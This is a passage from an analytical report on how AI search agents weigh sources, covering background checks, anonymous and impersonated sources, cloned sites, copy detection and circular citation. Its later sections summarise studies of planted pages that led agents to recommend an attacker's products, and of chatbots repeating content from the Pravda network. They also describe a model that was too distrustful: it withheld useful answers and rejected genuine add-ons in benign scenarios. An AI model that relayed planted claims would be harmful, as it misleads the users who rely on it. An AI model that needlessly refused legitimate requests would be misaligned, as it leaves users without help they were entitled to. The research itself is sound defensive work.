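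Two of the researchers also graded 108 of the checks by hand. Most were clear and relevant, but those on local newspapers and stations were often uninformative. Among 34 local outlets, 71% of the scores for informativeness were 0 or 1 out of 3. Mistral 7B wrote of *The Jackson Sun*, a Tennessee newspaper, that it "may have editorial leanings that are not always immediately apparent", which could describe any newspaper. It added that there was no public record of the paper failing a fact-check, which is weak evidence of accuracy because fact-checkers rarely examine small local papers. The newspaper that reported the Ostrey Bridge closure would probably get a similarly uninformative check, although it may be one of the best sources on the closure.

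The instruction not to delete anything seems to have caused new faults. Llama 3.3's check on a Boston television station first reported no notable failed fact-checks, then added that a series on media bias had cited the station for distorting facts. Only three of the 108 checks contradicted themselves in this way, but a model that reads one of them has to resolve that contradiction as well as the original conflict.

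### Where to put the information

A developer can use a source's background check to remove documents, reorder them or inform the model as it answers. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* compares these uses on CONFACT, a set of 611 yes-or-no questions for which Google returned pages supporting both answers.

- *Filtering* drops pages from low-credibility sources before the system selects passages.
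- *Ranking* turns the background text into a number and adds 0.8 times that number to each passage's relevance score.
- *Generation* leaves the selection alone and places the background text beside each passage in the model's input.

Human annotators agreed that the pages conflicted for 287 of the questions. The correct answer to 236 of these is "no", so always answering "no" would be right 82% of the time. The table therefore shows macro F1, which gives equal weight to both answers. The background information came from MBFC, and the models answered without reasoning first.

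| Use of the background information | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Filtering | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Generation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Generation performed best for all three models, and the order was the same on the full set of 611. Ranking was worse than using no background information. A reputable outlet's page may say little about the claim, and a bonus for credibility can push it above a page with better evidence. The program that converts text into a rating also chose the right one of three levels only about 70% of the time.

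The gains from generation are small, at most 2.7 points in this table. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, the background text raised Mistral's F1 by more, from 68.0 to 72.4. The paper's discussion attributes a 10-point gain for Llama to the background information, but its results show a gain of at most about 4 points when the rest of the prompt is the same.

MBFC had no report for some sources, so the researchers also tried filling the gaps with generated checks. Filtering documents with the generated checks lowered F1 in all six comparisons (three models on two sets of questions). Showing the checks as text beside the passages raised F1 slightly in four of the six when the models answered directly, but lowered it in four of the six when they reasoned first. As with credibility labels, an unreliable check does more damage when a program uses it to delete documents, but it can also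 mislead a model as text. On a question about whether the UK deficit had fallen under the Conservatives, a generated check wrongly described the blog Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the model relied on the blog and answered incorrectly.

Four researchers judging claims from CONFACT did no better with the extra information. They were right 49.5% of the time with no background information, 50.3% with MBFC's reports and 48.5% when generated checks filled the gaps, but 20 claims are too few for these differences to be meaningful. The lack of improvement is still a reason to be cautious about Schlichtkrull's results, because a check can make a decision feel easier without making it more accurate.

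### Misleading pages that contain no commands

Background checks may matter more for agents, which can spend a user's money based on what they read. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes attacks in which a page misleads an agent with false or biased information instead of hidden instructions. For example, a seller might falsely promise to refund 90% of an air fare after three days. The page contains no command for a defence to detect, but an agent looking for cheap flights may still buy the ticket.

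Schlichtkrull's proposed defence follows the work of human fact-checkers.

1. Choose which claims to check, since checking all of them would cost too much.
2. Search for other evidence, including published fact-checks.
3. Investigate the sources, for example with background checks.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with set rules for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. Explain the decision to the user.

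The experiment tested something close to the fourth step alone. Schlichtkrull used Claude Opus 4 to draft 60 scenarios and edited them for plausibility. In each one, a model working on a task for a user had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to relay it. The 19 models relayed 88.6% of the documents by default. The rate was lowest for finance, at 71.4%, where a claim could be suspicious in itself. One advertisement promised returns of 8–12% a month, which compounds to at least 150% a year. The rate was highest for fake charities, at 99.5%, perhaps because their appeals can read just like those of real charities.

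Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both. The table shows the percentage of misleading documents that four of the models still passed on.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
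| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models. On average, the models relayed 39% of the documents with a fact-check, 15% with a source warning and under 5% with both. General advice to be sceptical helped much less. Grok 3's official prompt includes instructions not to trust sources blindly, and removing such lines raised the share it relayed only from 65% to 70%.

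These figures are an upper bound on what background checks can do, because Schlichtkrull wrote the warnings in advance and they were all correct. If a generated check contained the damaging fact for only 30% of bad sources, and GPT-4.1 otherwise behaved as if it had no check, it would pass on about 70% of the misleading documents (0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 90%). The fact-checks were equally idealised, since by Schlichtkrull's account the best automated systems of the time reached the right verdict on only 60–65% of real claims.

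The test also couldn't detect false alarms. All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B passed along only 3.3% of the documents when it had a fact-check, and none when it had a source warning. It may have understood the warnings well, or it may reject any document that comes with criticism. If an agent did the latter, a competitor could easily get an honest seller's page rejected by publishing complaints about the seller.

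### The regress objection

A background check is itself a claim based on web pages, whose authors also have motives. If a model needs a check before it can trust a news article, it seems to need another check before it can trust the first, and so on without end. Schlichtkrull raises this objection in the 2024 paper and concedes that background checks can't establish trust conclusively. They can only extend it from sources the user already trusts.

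I think this reply is adequate in principle, because an uncertain check still provides information. Suppose that, according to a background check, a source is right 90% of the time, and there is an 80% chance that the check is correct. If the check is wrong, the source is right only half the time. The source's effective reliability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and its likelihood ratio is about 4.6 instead of 9. If a second round of checking raises the 80% to 90%, the ratio rises to about 6.1. Doubt about the check therefore reduces the source's weight without removing it, and a model can stop checking when another round would no longer change its answer.

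A more serious problem is that the chain of checks can lead back to the source under investigation. In Wineburg and McGrew's study, one historian left minimumwage.com to search for information about it, but got a page of results from the organisation behind the site. A program that looks up who owns an outlet may likewise take its answer from the outlet's own "About" page. The fact-checker whose search Wineburg and McGrew describe in most detail avoided this by following a citation to a *New York Times* reporter, who had visited the institute's address and seen no sign that it had an office there. She could end her search there because she trusted the reporter's first-hand account.

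Users would differ in which sources they accept without further checking, so Schlichtkrull suggests an interactive system that lets readers open background checks on the sources used in each check until they reach a source they accept. An agent that works unattended has no reader to do this, so its developer has to choose the trusted starting points in advance. That choice would be open to the same disputes as NewsGuard's and MBFC's ratings.

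## Anonymous, pseudonymous and impersonated sources

Credibility labels and background checks both depend on knowing the source, so they don't work on an anonymous page. An unknown source usually deserves less weight than a reliable one, but it still deserves some. Impersonation is more dangerous because it leads to the wrong source being checked, and the false page can then receive the real source's good rating.

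### What a speaker has to lose

People tell the truth partly because lying can have bad consequences for them. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, builds on costly signalling theory, which biologists use to explain why animals' signals stay reliable even when an animal could gain by bluffing. A peacock's tail is a good sign of health because a weak bird couldn't grow one. Some sparrows have plumage badges that signal dominance, and other birds attack or exclude a sparrow whose badge is misleading. Human speech works more like the badge. A false statement is easy to make, but people who catch it trust the speaker less and tell others.

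A lie then pays only if

gain > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose a columnist would gain £1,000 from a false story but has a one in ten chance of being exposed and losing work worth £50,000. The expected loss is £5,000, so the story isn't worth publishing. If the columnist posts the same story anonymously and nobody can trace it, the expected loss is zero, so any gain makes it worth posting.

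In the odds rule, this deterrent lowers the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a source will affirm a false claim. It has less effect on honest mistakes, since listeners punish those less than lies, so an anonymous engineer's claim about a bridge can be better evidence than a named columnist's.

Marsili offers the theory as a guide for future experiments, and much of it is untested. The theory also implies that listeners should discount anonymous claims because the speakers risk little by making them. On the anonymous forum 4chan, some users give up their anonymity to gain credibility, for example by posting a photo of themselves with the date. Language models also prefer attributed text, but in tests by Schuster and colleagues, attribution to a random username was enough to sway them.

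### Pseudonyms

Readers can't check an anonymous author's record, and the author has no reputation to protect. A pseudonym, a stable name other than the author's own, can provide both a record and a reputation within one platform. Marsili's example is @SwiftOnSecurity, an X account with a reputation for reliable cybersecurity advice.

Someone caught lying under a pseudonym may lose the account, but they can often keep their job and friends and start again under another name. They can also invent a medical degree or a home town. Marsili therefore ranks pseudonymous testimony as more reliable than anonymous testimony but less reliable than ordinary testimony.

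A pseudonym is little more useful to a model than no name unless the model has access to the user's record. Search results may have no author field, in which case the model would have to open the user's profile to tell a member of ten years from someone who joined that morning.

Some platforms have safeguards that make anonymous contributions more reliable. Wikipedia relies on anonymous and pseudonymous editors, and Marsili credits its reliability to strong community oversight and incentives for good contributions. An edit that has survived years of scrutiny is better evidence than one made a minute ago, regardless of who wrote them. Verification can also help, but only if it is hard for impostors to get. After X began selling verification, accounts impersonating companies and politicians multiplied.

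A good reputation within a group isn't always a sign of accuracy. Members of a flat-earth forum can earn one by posting "proofs" that the earth is flat.

### Missing and misleading identities

An unsigned page is not anonymous if readers can identify who is responsible for it. The roads agency's notice about Ostrey Bridge may not name an author, but the agency is responsible for it. If the same notice appeared on an unfamiliar domain, readers could not tell who was responsible.

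Public registration records often hide a domain owner's name. Many honest people want that privacy, so a hidden owner is weak evidence against a site. The greater problem is that readers can't tell when one owner runs many sites. Marsili describes a network of more than 400 sites, including Natural News, that one man ran but that appeared independent. If one site in a network loses credibility, the others can carry on, so the owner risks much less than a newspaper would.

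A known domain can also change owners. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company Brown Brothers Media bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-generated articles under fake writers' names. Until someone rates such a site again, its rating still reflects the work of its former staff.

Even when the owner stays the same, a domain's reputation may not extend to everyone who writes for it. *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the trade publication Press Gazette raised doubts about whether four prolific cryptocurrency writers exist, and that some sites removed their articles. *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (Rijo, 2026) reports that their bylines had appeared in *Entrepreneur*, *Forbes* and *CIO*, and that two agencies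 named as their employers denied employing them. The writers may exist, but a domain-level label would give them the credibility that staff reporters had earned.

A real name can also be misleading. In *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline*, Abu-Fadel (2026) describes a journalist who left a gaming site in March and later found his name on 28 casino articles that he says he didn't write. A model that looked him up would find a real career unconnected to the articles.

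### An invented byline

In September 2026, Canadian news outlets withdrew articles by "Daniel Robson" after learning that he appeared not to be a real person. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) traces the discovery to an editor at the Turkish news site *Türkiye Today*, who asked Les Perreaux, editor of the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, to vouch for Robson. Perreaux realised he couldn't, and learned that Robson had refused a video call. He reread the correspondence and the material Robson had sent, and found signs of AI writing. Policy Options (2026) removed its Robson article because it couldn't resolve its concerns about his identity.

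Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026) describes a writer who dealt with editors by email. The site believes the persona's purpose was to attack Moroccan dissidents. Perreaux thought AI was a smaller part of the story than the person pretending to be someone else.

Before the withdrawals, a model would have seen an established outlet, a named author and a date on each article. A search for the author would have found more articles in other established outlets, although none of those outlets had confirmed who he was. The *Türkiye Today* editor found the problem by asking for a call and then asking a previous publisher to vouch for the author. A search agent could look for evidence outside the articles that a writer exists, such as an employer's staff page, but an impostor can fake some of that too.

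### A cloned news site

The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), a news outlet, discovered a copy of its own website on 24 September. The copy reproduced the site's design, branding, contact details and genuine articles as of the day before. It added one article the newsroom had never published, about an anti-corruption raid on property linked to a former defence official. The outlet rejects the allegations. Its managing editor called the copy an influence operation with clear traces to Russia, and said known Russian disinformation outlets had spread the story before the fake site went up.

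Almost everything on the copy was real, so checking a sample of its articles would probably not have exposed it. If one of a clone's 100 articles is false, a reviewer who reads five at random will miss it 95% of the time. A background check on the outlet's name would have returned accurate information about the original website rather than the copy.

The New Voice of Ukraine advises readers to check the domain and to search for the story on its official site. Software can easily check the domain. A program that looks up ratings by exact domain will find none for a cloned site, but one that matches the site's name or logo will give the clone the original's rating. The program must also prevent the language model from overriding the lookup result because the page title contains a familiar name. Signed provenance, which cryptographically ties content to its publisher, could strengthen this check.

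Impersonating real news outlets is common, and cloning whole sites is one way to do it. NewsGuard counted at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets in 21 countries between March 2023 and September 2026, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). NewsGuard attributes them to three campaigns with links to the Kremlin. Many imitated broadcasters' video reports. The headline of NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* gives an increase of 850% over the last year.

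Impersonation also affects official sites. Euronews' *Ukraine warns of fake government and media sites tied to Russia* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's security agency that Russia impersonates government websites to spread disinformation and collect personal data. Since models tend to favour government sources, a convincing copy of a ministry's site could persuade them more than a copy of a newspaper's.

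### How much weight an unknown source deserves

Suppose that half of all unrated sources are right 90% of the time about yes-or-no claims, and the other half are right 50% of the time. If a model can't tell which kind it has, it should expect the source to be right with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the source raises even odds to a probability of only 0.70. Averaging the two groups' likelihood ratios, 9 and 1, gives a ratio of 5 and so a probability of 0.83, which is too high because most of the false statements come from the weaker group.

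A developer might instead treat "unrated" as "false". If this means ignoring the source, the probability stays at 0.50 and the model loses some useful evidence. If it means counting the source's statement against the claim, the rule makes sense only when unrated sources are wrong more than half the time. Suppose one unrated page in ten is planted and always wrong, and the rest are the same even mixture as before. An unrated page is then still right 63% of the time. Ignoring unrated pages could be reasonable on subjects that attract many planted pages, such as which product to buy.

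In the Ostrey Bridge example, the only possible dates are 4 May and 11 May. Based on the agency's notice, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of 4 May, a probability of 0.80. Counting the forum post as an unknown source lowers the odds to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 0.63. 4 May is still more likely, but the lower probability gives the assistant more reason to look for a newer notice before a lorry sets off.

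Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, similarly argues that people who use AI can err by trusting too little as well as too much, because too little trust wastes the benefit of relying on someone else. Kubsch distinguishes sensitivity, or how well a reader tells sound claims from unsound ones, from the criterion, or how readily the reader trusts. A rule that rejects every unrated page changes only the criterion. The model rejects more false claims but also more true ones, and gets no better at telling them apart. People also seem to trust too little, since Marsili cites research in which they misjudged true content as false more often than the reverse.

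A label of "unknown", separate from "low", would allow a source's rating to improve as its claims prove correct. If a forum user from the mixture above makes five claims that turn out to be right, the chance that the user belongs to the better group rises from 50% to 95%. The user's next claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 7.3 instead of 2.3.

Agreement among unknown sources needs more caution. A single unknown source gives a probability of 0.70, and three independent ones that agree give 0.93 (odds of 12.7 to 1). But if there is a 30% chance that one seller controls all three and would publish the same claim whether or not it was true, the probability falls to 0.63 (odds of about 1.7 to 1), which is lower than for a single source without that suspicion.

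### The case for anonymous sources

The argument from reputation assumes that speakers suffer for lying, but whistleblowers can suffer for telling the truth. Suppose that when a company hides a defect, there is a 5% chance that an employee will reveal it by name and a 40% chance that one will reveal it anonymously. When there is no defect, nobody alleges one by name, but there is a 10% chance of a false anonymous allegation. An anonymous allegation then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of a defect. The absence of a named allegation has a ratio of 0.95, so it is almost no evidence that the product is safe. In this example, a model that accepts only named sources would miss 95% of the hidden defects.

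People under repressive governments face the same problem with higher penalties. Models tend to favour official sources, but here the official source may have a motive to deny the claim. Anonymous critics of a government can be wrong or dishonest, and the Robson affair suggests that false identities can also be used to attack dissidents.

Philosophers disagree about how much to trust anonymous speakers by default. According to Marsili, Sanford Goldberg argues that listeners are entitled by default to believe ordinary testimony but not anonymous testimony, while Karen Frost-Arnold and others describe ways anonymity can help people gain knowledge. A model with a search tool can partly avoid this dispute by treating an anonymous claim as a lead to investigate, which requires less confidence than repeating it.

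Specialist forums often make claims easier to check. A programmer who posts a fix under a username usually includes the steps, and other users can try them and report what happened. These replies partly substitute for a named author's reputation, so a retrieval system that returns the post without them removes much of the reason to believe it.

Newspapers can also vouch for sources they don't name. The reporter may know the source well and can check that they hold the job they claim. The newspaper then stakes its reputation on the source being real and having access to the information, and to a lesser extent on the source being right. Giving the claim the newspaper's full credibility rating would overstate its reliability, but treating it like an unsigned post would ignore the reporter's checks.

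A preference for institutions may also silence marginal voices. A small community may have no rated outlet, and its members may publish mainly on personal pages or social media. If residents report polluted water and the water authority denies it, a model that ranks government above individuals will side with the authority, even when the authority's conduct is in question. If answers seldom cite the residents' pages, rating services have less reason to review them, and the pages stay unrated.

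Giving extra weight to people who say they belong to a marginal group wouldn't solve this, because anyone can say so. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026) describes a news site with three AI journalists, one of them posing as an Inuk reporter covering Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic. A better test is what the source was in a position to know. Residents can see and smell their tap water, so their reports are good evidence that something is wrong with it but weaker evidence about which chemical is responsible.

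### How often search agents endorse planted claims

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of planting pages to exploit these signals of trust. They gave 13 models 44 tasks in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and added content promoting a particular product or service to the search results. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer recommended that product or service. Each model took 264 tests, six versions of each task. The experiment used a simulated search service, so none of the planted content went onto the public web.

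Attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time on average, with a range from 0.0% to 31.4%. The table shows six of the models, with separate figures for the three most effective attack types.

| Model | All attacks | One false authority | Several agreeing sources | False authority and sources citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
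| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The other attacks relied on hidden text or misleading search summaries and rarely worked.

These rates assume that the planted content has already reached the search results, so the risk in an ordinary search is lower. They may also miss some of the harm, since with the most effective type of attack, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the product still shifted noticeably towards the attacker's goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score is strong evidence of resistance, but 264 tests on only 44 tasks can't show that its true failure rate is zero.

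Resistance to planted pages depended most on the choice of model, and the two most resistant models seemed to achieve it in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, which suggests that it relied on its internal knowledge. That would help less with a product that appeared after its training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most of the three models compared but was the least resistant, so searching more did not guarantee protection.

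Prompting models to scrutinise sources, cross-check claims and watch for injected instructions also helped. It lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The default set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 but not Gemini 3 Flash, whose failure rate with a single false authority rose by 31.8 percentage points.

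On Gemini 3 Flash, repeating a single source made almost no difference to an attack's success rate. Adding apparently separate sources that agreed raised the rate from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. The models Schuster and colleagues tested, however, responded strongly to exact repeats. The newer model may be better at ignoring duplicates, or the difference may come from the task. In either case, discarding duplicates would not stop an attacker who can present several identities.

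Chen and colleagues also found a case of too much distrust. In ten further scenarios, users asked for OpenClaw add-ons to handle tasks such as booking travel or running payroll. When the search results included planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a fabricated add-on all ten times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. With ordinary search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a sound answer every time, but Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons, although both were real. When the researchers changed four of the scenarios so that the add-on only had to read information, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still withheld a useful answer in three.

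## Copies, aggregators and the loss of a claim's origin

Much of what a web search returns is second-hand. A claim's origin is the person, body or record it first came from, and an intermediary is any site, account or system that passes it on. Intermediaries tend to drop information about the origin, so a credibility label usually applies to the last site to carry a claim rather than the source that made it. Copying also creates source dependence, in which several pages agree only because they share an origin.

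### How a claim loses its source

Suppose the roads agency's notice about Ostrey Bridge is repeated more times than in the earlier example. A Polish site for lorry drivers translates the aggregator's rewrite, a driver posts the news on social media, and an assistant summarises the post.

| Version | Source a reader can see | What this step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report | Newspaper, reporter | The notice's reference number and full wording |
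| Syndicated copy | Second outlet, same reporter | The first newspaper's domain, and any correction it makes later |
| Aggregator's rewrite | Aggregator | The reporter's name, the mention of the agency and the limit to heavy vehicles |
| Polish translation | Polish haulage site | The English wording, so a text search no longer matches it to the notice |
| Social media post | A username | The link and the date |
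| Assistant's summary | The assistant | The username, unless the assistant cites the post |

The driver's account would get a low label or none, although the date came from the best authority on the bridge. The opposite error, which is worse, occurs when a newspaper repeats a false date from an anonymous account and the date gets the newspaper's label. Corrections also tend not to reach copies. If the agency moves the closure to 11 May, it will update its own page, but most copies will probably keep the old date.

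A study of AI and propaganda went through a similar chain in July 2026. Demos, a British think tank, tested how five AI models handled material from a sanctioned Russian group. *AI Manipulation*, a page by the study's co-author Miller, gives the number of responses as 3,000 and the main result as 16.6%. The British newspaper *The Observer* covered the study, the Ukrainian site zn.ua repeated the story, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) then credited zn.ua. InternetUA gives the result accurately, as about one in six, but it links to the *Observer* article and zn.ua's home page, not to the study, and doesn't give the study's title. A rating of InternetUA would give a model almost no information about the quality of Demos's research.

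### What copying does to the odds

Three independent sources with r = 0.8 raise a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.985. One such source and two copies of it raise the probability only to 0.8, as with the four pages about the bridge.

A model seldom knows whether a page is a copy, but even a modest chance of copying removes much of the page's value. If a second source has reliability r and a probability c of having copied the first, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of

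(c + (1 − c) × r)/(c + (1 − c) × (1 − r))

With r = 0.8, the ratio is 4 when copying is impossible, about 2.3 when c is 0.2, and 1.5 when c is 0.5.

Copying also introduces errors. Suppose each hop keeps a yes-or-no claim intact with probability 0.95 and otherwise reverses it. An origin with reliability r then has an effective reliability after k hops of

0.5 + (r − 0.5) × 0.9ᵏ

where 0.9 is 0.95 minus 0.05. For an origin that is right 90% of the time, this gives about 0.79 after three hops, and the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3.8. After ten hops the reliability is 0.64.

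Copies are therefore of some use for checking one another. If two separate three-hop chains from the same origin agree, the probability rises from 0.79 to 0.88, because the claim is unlikely to have been garbled in both. More agreeing chains can't raise it above 0.9, the reliability of the origin.

### Finding copiers by their mistakes

If pages don't disclose their sources, a program can look for copying in the claims themselves. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposes a method that uses shared errors as evidence. Two pages that make the same correct claim may have reached it independently, but the same unusual error on both pages is probably a result of copying.

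The method updates the odds that one of two sources copies from the other. It needs four starting values, and for a test on bookshops the researchers assumed that:

- 20% of pairs involve copying
- a copier copies 80% of its values
- sources get 20% of their own values wrong
- each question has 100 possible wrong answers.

Putting these values into their formula gives the effect of each comparison:

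| What the two sources state | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same true value | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false value | Multiplied by about 400 |
| Different values | Multiplied by 0.2 |

Two independent sources would both state the truth 64% of the time, so a shared true value is little evidence of copying. They would state the same false value only 0.04% of the time. Ten shared true values in a row raise the probability of copying from 20% to about 61%, while one shared false value raises it from 20% to 99%.

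The program has to identify false values to detect copiers, and vice versa. Dong and colleagues solve this by repeating both steps.

1. Estimate the probability of copying for every pair of sources, without assuming which values are true.
2. Count the votes for each value, reducing a source's vote by the probability that it copied from a source already counted.
3. Treat the value with the most votes as true.
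4. Recalculate the copying probabilities with these values, and repeat from step 2 until the answers stop changing.

In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source 1 lists all five correctly, and sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, with a few changes.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
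| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gives the wrong values for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. In the first round, the program assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between sources 1 and 2 because they share three values. Once it classifies those values as true, the probability falls to 0.18, while the probability of copying among sources 3, 4 and 5 stays above 0.95. The program then gets four of the five right. A version that also estimates each source's accuracy gets Carey right too. TruthFinder, an earlier algorithm that scores sources by their agreement, selects every value from source 3.

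Dong and colleagues used data from 877 online bookshops to infer who wrote each book, and checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote among the bookshops was right for 71% of them. Allowing for the bookshops' accuracy alone raised this to 79%, allowing for copying between them alone to 83%, and allowing for both to 87%. A majority vote among ten of the bookshops that others seemed to copy most was right only 58% of the time.

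In a simulation where four-fifths of the sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy did worse than a simple majority vote when the program didn't account for copying. Heavily copied sources agreed with many others, so the program rated them the most accurate.

### Why this is harder on the open web

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method can't detect copies of a source that is always right. This weakness matters most when a good source finally makes a mistake. Forty sites that have always copied an accurate agency look like forty accurate sources, and when the agency publishes a wrong date, all forty repeat it. The four pages that give 4 May for Ostrey Bridge would raise no suspicion if the date were right. The aggregator's claim that the closure applies to all traffic is better evidence of copying, because a sixth page that repeated it would probably have taken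 it from the aggregator.

Shared errors are also weaker evidence of copying when few wrong answers are possible. Under the bookshop assumptions, sharing the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. Shared outdated facts are weaker evidence too, because independent sources can easily rely on the same old information. Dong and colleagues adjust for this in an extended version of the method.

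The method also needs a lot of data. Dong and colleagues compared bookshops only if they had at least ten books in common, whereas a search about a bridge may return five pages with one relevant date each. A search agent would usually do better to compare the pages' wording, links and publication times. The 2015 survey makes a similar point about Twitter, where records of who follows and reposts whom show dependence more directly than the claims do.

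People can hide copying by varying the copies. In another simulation, Dong and colleagues tested groups of false sources against 25 ordinary ones. A thousand false sources that copied one another exactly on every question couldn't establish a single false value, but six were enough when each copied only half its values and picked the rest at random. Language models make varied text easy to produce, so copy detection is probably a weaker defence against deliberate deception than against ordinary republishing.

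### Circular citation

A claim can seem independently confirmed when a page cites a source that copied the claim from that page. In 2008 an American student added a nickname he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers later used the name, and the article then cited one of them as the source for it. In 2009 someone added an invented "Wilhelm" to the many first names listed in the Wikipedia article on Germany's new economics minister, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg. News outlets printed it, and Wikipedia's editors cited one of those reports as evidence for the name.

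The newspapers in these cases had good reputations, but their agreement was almost no evidence for the names (a likelihood ratio of about 1), because a reporter who copies from Wikipedia will print a name whether or not it is real. Credibility labels based on those reputations would have made the false names look well supported.

Wikipedia keeps the past versions of its pages, so a program can usually find when a claim first appeared on a page. If the cited article is newer than the claim, the citation may be circular, although editors also often add good sources to old claims. This check doesn't work for most other websites, which don't keep a public history of their pages.

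### How many claims lead back to a source

Wikipedia should be one of the easier places to trace a claim, because its rules require citations for much of its content. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,485 English-language biographies in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* They split sentences into about 147,000 small claims and had GPT-4o mini judge whether the rest of the article supported claims in its introduction and whether the cited sources supported claims in its body.

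In the analysed portion, 26.5% of body claims had no support in their accessible cited sources, and 19.3% of claims in introductions had no support in the body. Researchers couldn't trace 82% of the introductory claims to an outside source, because the supporting body sentences had no citation of their own. Search engines and assistants are most likely to show the introduction.

These figures measure whether claims could be traced to a source, not whether they were true. The study left out paywalled and printed sources, and many articles rely heavily on books. A citation at the end of a paragraph may also cover earlier sentences in it. People found the judgments difficult too. Agreement between the human annotators was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The share of claims without support anywhere is therefore uncertain,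 but an automated system is blocked by the same paywalls and can use only the sources it can open.

Tracing a claim also gets harder when its evidence is spread over several sentences. When a single source sentence supported a claim, the best first-stage search method that Walden and colleagues tried ranked it in the top five results 92% of the time. When the evidence lay in three sentences, the top five contained only 66% of it.

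An AI assistant adds another step between a claim and its origin. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. If a summary drew on pages as traceable as these Wikipedia biographies, and the two kinds of failure were independent, readers could trace only about 65% of its claims to the cited page and then to that page's own source.

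### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard counted about 150 sites and found that they aggregate content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce nothing original.

The Pravda network republishes stories from sanctioned outlets such as RT on domains with no obvious connection to the original source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a 2025 investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly half the links were on Russian-language pages, and 133 were on English ones. Through such links, Wikipedia can end up citing stories that editors might have rejected under the original outlet's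 name. People who cite the network don't always trust it, though. X users who cited it in notes attached to other people's posts mostly did so to debunk its claims.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a NewsGuard audit, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez attribute the result to the network's deliberate effort to influence chatbots by publishing a large volume of articles, 3.6 million in 2024. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming.

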